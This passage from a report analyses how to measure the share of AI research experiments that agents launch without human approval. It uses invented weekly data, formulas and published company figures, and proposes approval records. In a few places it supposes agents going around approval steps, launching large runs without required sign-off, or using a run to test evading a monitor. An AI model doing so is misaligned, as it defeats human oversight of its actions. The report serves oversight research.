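| A | Individual | 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 10 |
| B | Batch | 200 | 18 | 3,600 | 4 |
| C | Budget | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 5 |
| D | Blanket, for evaluations | 280 | 0.5 | 140 | 14 |
| E | None | 10 | 26 | 260 | 2 |
| All | | 1,000 | 10 on average | 10,000 | 35 |

### The formula

To calculate a share, the company first ranks the kinds of approval from tightest to loosest. The order here is individual approval, batch approval, budget, blanket approval and no approval. It then picks the loosest kind it will accept as sign-off. It also gives each run a weight, w, which is the amount that run adds to the count. Then:

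unapproved share = sum of w over runs whose approval is looser than the accepted level ÷ sum of w over all runs

If every run has a weight of 1, the formula gives the share of runs that lacked sign-off. If each run is weighted by its GPU-hours, the formula gives the share of computing that lacked sign-off. To count campaigns, the company gives each run a weight of 1 divided by the number of runs in its campaign, so that the weights in each campaign add up to 1. To leave out evaluations, it gives them a weight of zero.

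If the company counts only individual and batch approvals as sign-off, groups C, D and E lack it. They account for 500 + 280 + 10 = 790 of the 1,000 runs (79.0%), 5 + 14 + 2 = 21 of the 35 campaigns (60.0%), and 2,000 + 140 + 260 = 2,400 of the 10,000 GPU-hours (24.0%). Excluding the evaluations, 510 of the remaining 720 runs lack sign-off (70.8%).

The other figures come from the same steps. The last row adds to the denominator 250 runs that researchers launched themselves.

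| Counting by | Individual approval only | Also batches | Also budgets | Also blanket rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 99.0% (990 of 1,000) | 79.0% (790) | 29.0% (290) | 1.0% (10) |
| Campaign | 71.4% (25 of 35) | 60.0% (21) | 45.7% (16) | 5.7% (2) |
| GPU-hour | 60.0% (6,000 of 10,000) | 24.0% (2,400) | 4.0% (400) | 2.6% (260) |
| Run, without evaluations | 98.6% (710 of 720) | 70.8% (510) | 1.4% (10) | 1.4% (10) |
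| Run, with human launches | 79.2% (990 of 1,250) | 63.2% (790) | 23.2% (290) | 0.8% (10) |

The company could truthfully report anything from 0.8% to 99.0% for the same week.

### Which choices matter most in this week

The reported share depends most on which level of approval counts as sign-off. The share of runs without sign-off falls by 98 percentage points from the strictest level to the loosest, and 50 of those points come from accepting approval of a budget. The share of GPU-hours falls by only 20 points from accepting budget approval but by 36 from accepting batch approval, because the sweeps used more computing than the budgeted runs.

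The next choice, between counting runs and counting GPU-hours, changes the share by 55 percentage points if the company accepts batches, but by less than two if it accepts everything.

Including evaluations hardly changes the share at the strictest level, where nearly all runs lack sign-off. If the company accepts budgets but not blanket rules as sign-off, 280 of the 290 unapproved runs are evaluations, and leaving evaluations out cuts the share from 29.0% to 1.4%. Including human launches in the total lowers the share by a fifth at every level, which is at most 20 percentage points.

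The ranking of approvals is a choice, since a budget that doesn't specify the experiments arguably gives less control than a rule that permits twelve named tests. If the company accepted batch approvals and blanket rules as sign-off, but not budgets, 510 of the 1,000 runs (51.0%) and 22.6% of the GPU-hours would lack sign-off, two figures that are not in the table.

A company that counts campaigns needs one more rule for those that mix kinds of approval. Suppose the ten runs in group E were extra settings that an agent had added to two of the approved sweeps, five to each sweep of 50. The week would then have 33 campaigns. If all kinds of approval count, 5 of the 55 runs in each extended sweep are unapproved, and the formula gives an overall share of 0.6%. A company that counts a campaign as unapproved if any of its runs lacked approval would report 2 of 33, or 6.1%. If it required every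 run to lack approval, it would report zero.

### Weighting by GPU-hours on real clusters

The difference between counting runs and counting GPU-hours can be even larger on real clusters. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examines six months of jobs from 2023 at Shanghai AI Laboratory. On one of the two clusters studied, pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, made up 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluations made up 92.9% of jobs but 0.8% of GPU time.

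If the laboratory had individually approved every pretraining job and nothing else, 96.8% of jobs but only 6.0% of GPU time would have lacked sign-off. If it had instead approved every evaluation and nothing else, 7.1% of jobs and 99.2% of GPU time would have lacked sign-off. A reader who saw only the job counts would think the second policy was much stricter, although it would have left almost all the computing unapproved.

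These jobs predate today's research agents, and agents may produce a different mix. An agent that works in five-minute runs of equal size, as in autoresearch, would have the same share by run and by GPU-hour. But more recent data show a similar imbalance. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster that one project used to develop medical language models. Jobs on 17 or more machines, each with eight GPUs, were 3.3% of the total but took 73.3% of the GPU time.

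How a company treats crashed runs also matters less when the share is weighted by GPU-hours. On that cluster, 16.9% of jobs failed but used only 0.3% of the GPU time. Suppose the invented week had the same proportions and all the failures were in group C. Leaving them out would lower the share by run from 79.0% to 74.7% if the company accepts batches, and raise it from 29.0% to 34.9% if it also accepts budgets. The GPU-hour shares would change by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

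A company that uses this weighting has to decide which hours to count. The Konishi paper measures the time a job holds its processors, busy or idle. Jobs on one or two machines spent about 70–75% of that time with the processors mostly idle, so small runs would count for even less if the company weighted runs by computation performed. Hours requested would be a worse choice than hours used, because users of the cluster often set a high limit on training and stopped the job when the model no longer improved. Cancelled jobs took 73.5% of all GPU time.

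Long runs can also span more than one reporting period. Of the jobs on 17 to 32 machines, 13.6% ran for more than a week. Since sign-off concerns the launch, all of a run's hours should count in the week it started. The GPU-hour share for that week is then provisional until every run started that week has ended.

The data should be easy to get. Chan and colleagues expect that leading AI companies already track their computing closely to manage costs, and they suggest that a classifier could label each cluster job by purpose. They warn that companies may sort their work into different categories. These differences would affect a share that leaves out evaluations more than one that includes all runs.

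The main objection to weighting by GPU-hours is that small runs barely count. The 280 evaluations are 28% of the week's runs but 1.4% of its computing. If an agent used one of them to test how to evade a monitor, that run would add half a GPU-hour to a total of 10,000. So although the GPU-hour share is a good measure of who controls the company's computing, it doesn't reliably reflect how many research decisions agents make without permission.

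Weighting can also change a comparison between two groups. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, weighting changed the gap in human review between code changes with and without detected AI use.

### What holds for any data

The sizes of these effects depend on the invented numbers, but the directions of several of them do not. For example, accepting a looser kind of approval in addition to all the tighter ones can never raise the share, because it can only remove runs from the numerator and leaves the denominator unchanged.

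Excluding a class of runs lowers the share of unapproved runs if all the excluded runs count as unapproved, and raises it if they all count as approved, except that a share of 100% or zero stays the same. Removing the evaluations therefore lowers the share from 29.0% to 1.4% when the company doesn't accept blanket rules as approval, but raises it from 1.0% to 1.4% when it does.

The shares by run and by GPU-hour are related by:

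share by GPU-hour = share by run × (average size of an unapproved run ÷ average size of all runs)

If the company accepts batches, the 790 unapproved runs average about 3.04 GPU-hours, compared with 10 for all runs, so their share of GPU-hours is 79.0% × 0.304, or 24.0%. The GPU-hour share is lower than the run share whenever unapproved runs are smaller than average, which is likely if a company saves individual approval for its largest runs. It is higher when unapproved runs are larger than average, and that deserves attention. The ten runs in group E, for example, average 26 GPU-hours, so they make up 1.0% of runs but 2.6% of GPU-hours.

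Including human launches in the total multiplies every share of runs by the agents' fraction of all launches, which is 0.8 here. For shares of GPU-hours, the factor depends on how much computing the human runs use. If the 250 human runs used 10,000 GPU-hours, as many as the agents' runs, every GPU-hour share would halve.

With 10,000 agent runs and the same 250 human ones, the factor for shares by run would be about 0.98, so including human launches would barely change the reported share. Pistillo and colleagues argue that any ratio of human to AI work will soon be a poor guide to how much companies have delegated, because agents work so fast and in such large numbers.

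They also warn that averages can hide individual lines of research that AI leads from start to finish. In the invented week, only 1.0% of runs lack sign-off when every kind of approval is accepted, but those runs make up two whole campaigns. Ten runs scattered across approved campaigns would produce the same 1.0%, even though no whole line of research would have gone ahead without sign-off.

### A false trend

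Suppose the agents in group C launch 1,000 runs of 2 GPU-hours each the following week, twice as many runs at half the length. They still use 2,000 GPU-hours under the same budget, and everything else stays the same.

| | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in group C | 500 | 1,000 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share by run, accepting batches | 79.0% (790 of 1,000) | 86.0% (1,290 of 1,500) |
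| Share by run, also accepting budgets | 29.0% (290 of 1,000) | 19.3% (290 of 1,500) |
| Share by GPU-hour, accepting batches | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Share by GPU-hour, also accepting budgets | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A company that doesn't count a budget as approval would report that the unapproved share had risen by seven percentage points, while one that does would report a fall of almost ten. Readers might conclude that the first company was losing control of its agents and the second was gaining it, although both had the same agents working under the same permissions.

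If a definition counts one run as several experiments, the unapproved share of experiments rises when such runs are classed as unapproved and falls when they are classed as approved. The shares of GPU-hours stay the same, because each group still uses the same amount of computing.

The rise to 86.0% can reflect a real change in what the agents do. If each shorter run tests a different idea, the agents are choosing twice as many experiments under the budget, and counting by run is meant to capture those choices. The rise is misleading only as evidence that the company has changed what it permits. The fall to 19.3% is harder to defend, since the number of runs without accepted approval is still 290.

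Run sizes can change during the normal course of a project. On the cluster that Konishi and colleagues describe, users regularly submitted jobs on 17 to 32 machines from mid-January to early March 2025. Jobs on 3 to 16 machines became more frequent from mid-February, probably because the project was moving from large-scale training to fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to particular tasks. Fortune reported a record number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI, but readers who don't know the size of the runs can't tell how much of such an increase comes from shorter ones.

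Weighting by GPU-hours can also produce a false trend. Suppose one of the ten individually approved runs uses 10,400 GPU-hours instead of 400, and nothing else changes. The week's total doubles to 20,000. For a company that accepts batches, the GPU-hour share falls from 24.0% to 12.0%, although the agents launched as much unapproved work as before. The share by run stays at 79.0%. Very large training runs are infrequent, so a weekly GPU-hour share could swing like this several times a year. A longer reporting period would smooth out some of these swings, and publishing the number of unapproved GPU-hours would show that it had stayed at 2,400.

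### Bounds for missing records

Now suppose the company can't trace the approval for 100 of the 500 budgeted runs, perhaps because an agent submitted them without the budget's reference number. If the company counts an approved budget as sign-off, the share of runs launched without sign-off is between 29.0% (290 of 1,000, if all 100 approvals existed) and 39.0% (390 of 1,000, if none did).

In general, the width of the range is:

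width = total weight of the runs that would count as approved only if their records turned up ÷ total weight of all runs

A missing record affects the reported share only if the approval would have counted as sign-off. A company that doesn't accept budgets would still report 79.0% with no uncertainty, because all 500 runs count as lacking sign-off whatever the records show. A company that accepts every kind of approval would report a range of 1.0% to 11.0%.

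Whether the share is measured by run or by GPU-hour determines which missing records make it most uncertain. The 100 budgeted runs used 400 GPU-hours, so the GPU-hour share lies between 4.0% and 8.0% if the company accepts budgets. If the company instead lost the approval records for five of the runs in group A, the share by run would be uncertain by only half a percentage point, but the share by GPU-hour could range from 4.0% to 24.0%.

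Since sign-off has to be recorded, the company should report 39.0% as its share and note that the figure would fall to 29.0% if it found all the missing approvals. An agent that went around the approval step would also leave a run with no traceable approval, so the 100 runs with missing approvals may well be ones launched without sign-off. Dropping them from the calculation, which gives 290 of 900, or 32.2%, would be reasonable if approvals went missing at random.

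A weekly change may also be smaller than the uncertainty. If the share is somewhere between 29.0% and 39.0% one week and exactly 35.0% the next, nobody can tell whether it rose or fell.

Gaps in the data can also lower the reported share. Bodkin and colleagues found traceable AI use in 17% of the code changes they studied by mid-2026, which they treat as a minimum because AI can write code without leaving a trace. If a company identifies agent launches by similar traces, it may mistake some of them for human launches. Those runs would then be left out of the numerator even if nobody had approved them.

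Runs missing from the log altogether are harder to deal with, because a company usually won't know how many there are and so can't calculate bounds on the share. Suppose the company does know that its agents launched 100 runs beyond the 1,000 it recorded. If it accepts budgets, the share is between 290 of 1,100 (26.4%), if all the missing runs had approval, and 390 of 1,100 (35.5%), if none did.

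An incomplete run log may still allow a bound on the GPU-hour share, because the cluster separately records how long its processors were in use. If the cluster recorded 10,300 GPU-hours for the agents and the run log accounts for 10,000, the missing runs used 300. If an approved budget counts as sign-off, 400 of the logged GPU-hours had none. The missing runs could raise that to at most 700, so the share is between 3.9% and 6.8% of the 10,300 GPU-hours, however many runs are missing.

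## What published company figures reveal about unapproved experiments

AI companies now publish a good deal about how much of their research AI does, but none of the headline figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released in 2026 measures the share of agents' experiments launched without human approval. A published figure can still be useful if it rules out some values for that share. For example, if a company reported that people had individually approved at least half of its agents' launches, no more than half could lack individual approval.

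Outsiders have little to work with beyond what companies publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the evidence on automated AI research depends on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

### What it means for Claude to lead a task

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Of the published figures, this is the easiest to mistake for the share of experiments launched without approval, but Anthropic presents it as a measure of how far AI is building its own next version. "Leads" is the fourth level on Epoch AI's scale of automation. The levels describe how people and AI divide a task, and none fully specifies whether a person approves each experiment before launch.

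| Level | How the work is divided | What it leaves open about launches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing | Nothing, since no agent takes part |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient | Little, since people still do the work |
| 2, "assists" | AI speeds up parts, and a human reviews everything | The review may come after the run |
| 3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close direction | The agent may start routine runs between human decisions |
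| 4, "leads" | AI does most of the task, and a human supervises and approves outputs | Every run may start before anyone approves anything |
| 5, "autonomous" | Little or no human involvement | A budget or standing rule may still cover the runs |

At level 4, people approve outputs rather than launches, so Claude could lead one task in which a researcher approved every run and another in which nobody approved any.

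Anthropic reportedly rated no work as fully autonomous, which means only that people stayed involved somewhere in each task. An agent can launch runs without permission at any autonomy level from 2 upwards, so the rating doesn't limit the share of experiments launched without approval.

The 26% is also a share of tasks, and tasks contain different numbers of runs. Suppose agents work on 100 tasks and lead 26 of them. If they launch ten runs without sign-off in each of those 26 tasks and two approved runs in each of the other 74, then 260 of 408 runs, or 64%, lack sign-off. If the 26 tasks are instead all memos and bug fixes that need no runs, the unapproved share is zero, but the company would still report 26%.

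Many research tasks don't involve launching an experiment. The six categories in Epoch AI's list are deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Even the subcategories of "Run", which covers executing training runs, mostly concern keeping runs and systems working. They are monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service reliable for a model's users. An agent could score highly on all three even if people started every job at the company.

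Epoch AI tried to split any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times. By that test, submitting a run and approving it should be separate tasks, because agents can already submit runs, while a company may reserve approval for people as long as it likes. Epoch AI also suggests sorting a company's internal AI usage logs into uses such as "deciding what experiment to run next". That would show who chooses experiments, but someone would still have to match those choices to approvals.

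The 26% estimate is also uncertain. Anthropic had its own models rate the tasks, reportedly using a sample of about 15,000. If that were a simple random sample from August, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point in either direction. Rating errors could matter far more. If the models wrongly counted 10% of the tasks Claude didn't lead as Claude-led, and missed 10% of the tasks it did lead, a measured 26% would correspond to a true figure of 20%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error. Epoch AI calls its own ratings on this scale quite subjective.

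The rise since February is harder to explain by rater bias, since an equally biased rater would have skewed the February figure too. The rise makes an increase in unapproved launches more likely, because an agent that handles a whole task has more chances to start runs. But Anthropic could have tightened its launch rules over the same months, and the index wouldn't show that.

### Agents, blocked actions and flagged transcripts

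Anthropic's second measurement, which concerns its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems, sounds closer to a measure of human sign-off. The company reportedly had about 30,000 agents working at once, and its controls reportedly blocked about one action in 47,000.

The number of agents gives some idea of how much work individual approval would take. If each of 30,000 agents launched one run a day, and a person spent two minutes on each request, reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours, or a full working day for 125 people. That could be possible for a large company, but two minutes allows only a cursory check of a training configuration. The actual load can't be calculated from the number of agents alone, because some may launch hundreds of runs and others may spend all day answering questions about old code.

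The block rate doesn't measure the unapproved share, because it counts actions that a control stopped rather than runs that went ahead. It is also calculated over all actions, and an agent may read files, edit code and check the queue dozens of times for every run it launches. The controls might block one action in 47,000 whether a human had approved every launch or none of them, as long as the unapproved launches involved nothing that the controls prohibit.

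A low block rate could mean that agents behave well or that the controls miss most of the actions they should block. Readers can't tell which without knowing how many of the allowed actions should have been blocked.

The number of transcripts that a monitoring system flags for people to read measures review, not whether people approved the experiments beforehand. It might still be worth publishing alongside the share of experiments launched without approval, since a company that lets agents launch experiments freely has more need to check what they did.

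The third measurement, how Anthropic allocates its computing, could eventually supply the denominator for a share weighted by GPU-hours, but only if the breakdown separated runs that agents launched from runs that people launched. A breakdown by purpose alone wouldn't be enough, because a researcher and an agent can both train a model for the same purpose. Anthropic describes these measurements as a snapshot and expects them to shift if companies agree to slow the pace of development.

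### OpenAI's count of experiments

OpenAI comes closer to measuring unapproved experiments because it counts experiments per "active experimenter." In August, that number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to greater use of its coding agent, Codex, but notes that its available computing also grew significantly.

In the post, "researcher" means any member of the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The post doesn't define "experiment", so outsiders can't tell whether a sweep counts as one experiment or many.

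The number of experiments per person can also rise just because fewer people are counted. Suppose 50 people run 1,000 experiments in a month, or 20 each. If ten of them move to planning and their agents' jobs go through the accounts of the other 40, the same 1,000 experiments come to 25 each, an increase of a quarter.

Still, a count per person could give a real bound if it covered only agent launches. Let n be the average number of agent launches per researcher in a week, and k the most that a researcher individually approves in a week, on average. Then:

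share without individual approval ≥ 1 − k ÷ n

If agents launch 60 experiments per researcher and each researcher individually approves at most 15, at least 75% of launches lack individual approval. That minimum approaches 100% as launches increase and the number of approvals a person is willing to give stays about the same. It applies only to individual approval, since one batch approval could cover all 60 launches. OpenAI's published count can't be used in this calculation as it stands, because it doesn't separate agents' experiments from people's.

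### Agent workdays and interventions

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August they did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure of 5.7 for November. OpenAI uses an eight-hour workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours. One agent running day and night for each researcher would nearly produce the August ratio.

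Agent workdays still can't be converted into launches. An agent that supervises an approved sweep overnight adds many hours and no unapproved runs.

Usage was also very uneven. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If experiment launches are similarly concentrated, a few teams could determine the share of the company's experiments that are launched without approval. A strict approval rule in most of the organisation would then hardly change that share.

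OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort what its agents wrote, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces. Every kind of research activity grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. That small fraction doesn't show that people still choose nearly all the experiments, because choosing one takes very few tokens. "Double the learning rate" is four words, while the code to carry it out and the log of the result may run to thousands. An agent working like autoresearch could choose every experiment and still produce mostly code.

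A company could also hand over many launches to agents without deciding to, because researchers stop asking people for help with broken experiments. Several teams that held office hours for this saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. If agents now repair those experiments and resubmit them, each changed resubmission is a new agent launch.

The finding about interventions comes closest to showing which decisions people made and which agents made. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks and whether people had stepped in. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

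A researcher can intervene without approving a launch, and approval she gave in her opening request may not count as an intervention. So we can't infer from the finding what fraction of launches people approved, even for these tasks.

OpenAI's finding on interventions implies that people didn't step in during some of the successful tasks, though fewer than half. If any of those tasks included experiment launches, and if clicking "approve" would have counted as an intervention, then a person could have signed off on those launches only before the task began or in its first instruction. A researcher with the underlying data could check this by looking for launches in the tasks without interventions. OpenAI's published percentages cover only tasks with a clear outcome, and the finding on interventions covers only those that succeeded.

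### What one week of restrictions would do to the share

Figures in OpenAI's post also show how new security rules could change the unapproved share. The figures cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries things and learns from a score. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required researchers to run Astra in more secure environments. In the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

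We can calculate from these percentages that the other models had been using roughly 2.9 times as much as Astra. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had required individual sign-off for every Astra run and no others.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Other models | 2.93 | 3.43 |
| Total | 3.93 | 3.84 |
| Share without sign-off | 75% | 89% |

Under that invented rule, the share of this computing done without sign-off would have risen by 15 percentage points (before rounding) in the week that OpenAI tightened its controls, while total computing would have fallen by about 2%. Researchers moved their work to models with fewer restrictions, as OpenAI also heard from its own staff. A reader who saw only the share would wrongly conclude that the company had become less cautious.

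To produce these figures, OpenAI had to know which class of model each run used and how many processors it had. It also reported that most Astra-class runs between 20 July and 6 August, weighted by processors, were meant to test safety and security improvements. A company that can label its runs by model and purpose already has much of what it needs to calculate the share of experiments launched without human sign-off, weighted by GPU-hours. The post does not identify who approved the runs, which the calculation would also require.

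### The pace of progress at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Outsiders with access to a company's private data might be able to fill in what the company leaves out. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though the assessment was mainly about speed. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that METR spent about 11 weeks on data that Anthropic provided and interviewed Anthropic employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports roughly 15 interviews.

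METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

These figures don't show what share of experiments ran without approval. Claude might double the pace of progress by writing better code for experiments that people approve one at a time, or by launching thousands of small runs that nobody approves. It most likely does some of each, and outsiders would see the same speed of progress in any of these cases.

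Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If Anthropic required a person's permission for every run, waiting for permission would probably become such a bottleneck, for the reason Pistillo and colleagues give. The finding is therefore evidence against such a strict rule, though only weak evidence, because people might approve runs in large batches or very quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can't see how METR reached its view.

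Redaction limits the assessment more generally. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw data including training metrics, the computing used in each area of training, test scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Most of this would help a competitor. The fraction of launches that a human approved would help much less, though the number of experiments and their GPU-hours might be sensitive. A company worried about revealing those totals could publish only percentages.

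METR's other report from the same work shows why readers might want more than a company's own conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two organisations interpreted the evidence differently even though they had access to much of the same private data. It would be at least as easy to disagree about whether a memo covered 500 launches.

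Google DeepMind's most recent public statement is even more general. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. All four activities can involve experiments. Kavukcuoglu's description fits both an AI that only suggests a correction when debugging a training run and one that applies the correction and restarts the run.

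Google's release speed can't be used to count unapproved experiments either. A lab can release models faster because its agents run more experiments, because it has more processors, or because it decides to release smaller improvements. Whatever the reason, the number of releases doesn't show how many experiments anyone approved.

### The numbers that are missing

OpenAI's published figures are not enough to calculate the share of experiments that agents launched without human sign-off. Multiplying its experiments per active experimenter by the number of active experimenters would give the total, but a reader would also need to know what fraction agents launched and what kind of approval those launches had.

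Suppose a company reports 40 experiments per active experimenter in a month and has 500 active experimenters, which makes 20,000 experiments. Agents launched 70% of them, or 14,000, and the company divides those by approval:

| Approval | Agent launches |
|---|---|
| Individual | 1,400 |
| Batch | 2,800 |
| Budget | 5,600 |
| Blanket | 3,500 |
| None | 700 |

If only individual and batch approvals count as sign-off, 9,800 agent launches lack it, which is 70% of agent launches and 49% of all experiments. Counting budgets and standing rules as well lowers those shares to 5% and 3.5%. Readers can calculate either result from the company's table.

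A company that wants to keep its totals secret could publish the same five groups as percentages, along with the agents' share of all launches and its definition of an experiment.

Spending figures couldn't replace a count of unapproved experiments. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, which would show whether a company was moving money from salaries to things like processors. Such a shift could mean that agents were launching more experiments, or only that people were launching larger ones. A more useful measure of computing to add would be the GPU-hours used by each of the five groups.

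## Recording, reporting and checking the count

To report its agents' launches by kind of approval, a company has to know which approval covers which run. A scheduler's log doesn't contain that link, so the company needs one record for each run and one for each approval, with a reference from the run's record to the approval's.

### A filled-in record

Suppose a researcher approves the twelve small training runs in the arithmetic campaign as a batch, and a subagent launches one of them that night. The record of that run, with invented entries, might look like this.

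| Run record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | R-0417 |
| Configuration | Small model, 20% worked examples, second repeat, code version 8c1f |
| Launcher | Agent 12 |
| Parent agent | Agent 3 |
| Campaign | Worked examples and arithmetic |
| Launch time | 3 November, 02:14 |
| Scheduler jobs | 88213, then 88240 from its checkpoint |
| GPU-hours | 40 |
| Approval | A-091 |

The last line refers to the record of the approval.

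| Approval record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approval | A-091 |
| Kind | Batch |
| Author | The researcher's name and login |
| Time | 2 November, 16:40 |
| Scope | Four proportions of worked examples, three runs each, small model only |
| Limit | 12 runs and 500 GPU-hours |
| Expiry | 9 November |

The cluster's software should create the run record, because an agent that skips the approval step might also fail to record the run. If no approval covers a run, the approval field stays empty and the run still counts. If two approvals cover it, the record should name the more restrictive one.

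Corrections should leave the old entry visible. Otherwise someone could attach an approval after the launch, and nobody could tell it from one given in time. The company also has to keep refused requests. A run log leaves these out because they never led to a run, but they are the best evidence that approvers sometimes say no.

### One number or a table

A single headline number is easy to remember and to follow from year to year. A safety policy or a law can also attach a consequence to it, such as an outside review if the share passes 80%. Such a threshold would answer Bodkin and colleagues' complaint, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, that nobody can say what value of the existing automation metrics would mean too much risk.

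A threshold for the share of experiments launched without sign-off would be arbitrary, and companies would have an incentive to change their definitions to stay below it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey in which an AI researcher made a similar point about limits on automated research: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself.

A table of experiments by kind of approval is harder to slant than a single figure. In the invented week, the table of five groups would have been the same whichever figure the company preferred to report. But few people will add up the rows themselves, and newspapers will probably print whichever number the company puts in its first paragraph.

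So a company should publish the table and use a fixed rule to derive its headline figure. The best candidate is the share of agent launches with neither individual nor batch approval, because under both kinds of approval someone had specified the runs. This is harsh on some carefully written blanket approvals, but nobody has to judge what an approver could have foreseen.

### Lowering the share without changing a decision

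If a company instead reports only uncovered launches, it can improve its figure by signing a single approval. Suppose its agents launch 1,000 runs in March. People answer 75 approval requests and refuse 15, and the 60 they grant cover 600 runs. The other 400 runs are small, and the company requires no approval for them.

On 1 April, the head of research signs a rule permitting any run below 50 GPU-hours, which includes all the small ones. The agents launch the same kinds of runs in April as in March, and people answer the same requests in the same way.

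| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Agent launches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Uncovered launches | 400 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Requests answered | 75 | 75 |
| Requests refused | 15 | 15 |
| Approvals in use | 60 | 61 |
| Covered runs per approval, on average | 10 | 16.4 |
| Runs under the largest approval | 50 | 400 |

The share falls from 40% to zero, although nobody has looked at any more experiments than before. Readers can detect this from the number of runs per approval, and more easily from the largest approval than from the average. A company that expected readers to check could split the rule into forty narrower ones covering ten runs each, which would bring the average back to 10, but the approval records would then show forty signatures within a few minutes.

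The refusal rate wouldn't reveal this trick, since it stays at 20%. The rate would drop if the company used a different trick, sending someone a request for each of the 400 small runs and having that person click "yes" to all of them. People would then answer 475 requests and still refuse only 15, or about 3%. A low rate can also have an innocent cause, because agents may learn to ask only for runs that people will accept.

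The April rule could also go out of date, as the year-old rule for evaluations did. A company should therefore report how many runs each standing rule covered, when someone last reviewed the rule, and when its wording last changed. Without the date of the last wording change, an old rule that was carelessly renewed would look up to date.

The April rule doesn't distort the proposed headline figure, but very long lists still can. An agent can write out 5,000 configurations in seconds, and a person can then give them all batch approval with one click. Reporting the number of runs per approval would reveal that too.

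### What the rules permit and what agents do

The AI permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose would describe a company's policy, whereas the unapproved share describes its practice. A company would list the actions its AI systems may take, such as changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models, and accessing sensitive systems or data. For each action, it would report what human review or approval is required by default, if any, and any notable exceptions.

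They think such lists are fairly easy to make, since a company that gives agents research work must already have decided what the agents may do. But the written rule may not match practice, because managers might grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. The listed actions also have to be specific enough to mean something and general enough to compare between companies with different systems. And a list doesn't show how reliable the agents are, so a permissive rule may be less worrying at a company whose agents rarely make mistakes.

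A permission list and a count of launches are each hard to interpret alone. This invented month puts them together.

| Kind of run | Approval the list requires | Agent launches | Launches without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard evaluations | Blanket | 3,000 | 0 |
| Training up to 100 GPU-hours | Budget | 900 | 20 |
| Training above 100 GPU-hours | Individual | 40 | 9 |

The list and the total together show that agents started nearly a quarter of the large training runs without the approval the company says it requires. Someone who read only the list would think that a person approves every large run, and the total alone would probably not worry them, because only 29 of 3,940 launches (0.7%) had no valid approval.

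Neither would reveal that a person had signed whatever an AI system recommended. Chan and colleagues suggest a survey that could. It would ask researchers how AI was involved in high-stakes decisions, such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing computing between teams, and deploying a model. For each decision or type of decision, respondents would tick whether AI:

- generated the options that people chose from
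- supplied analysis that informed the decision
- drafted the memo or other documents
- made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes
- raised a risk that changed the decision

They would then rate how crucial the AI's involvement was and describe how people oversaw it. A company could add these questions to the form people already use to sign off on major training runs.

The survey answers would be subjective, and researchers might understate the AI's part to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. The company would first have to agree on which decisions are high-stakes, and the survey would miss most of the small runs that dominate a count of launches. Still, it would distinguish a researcher who chose an experiment herself from one who accepted an agent's proposal unchanged, which the approval record can't do.

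### Matching runs to approvals

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that independent organisations verify the results, or collect the data under a standard protocol.

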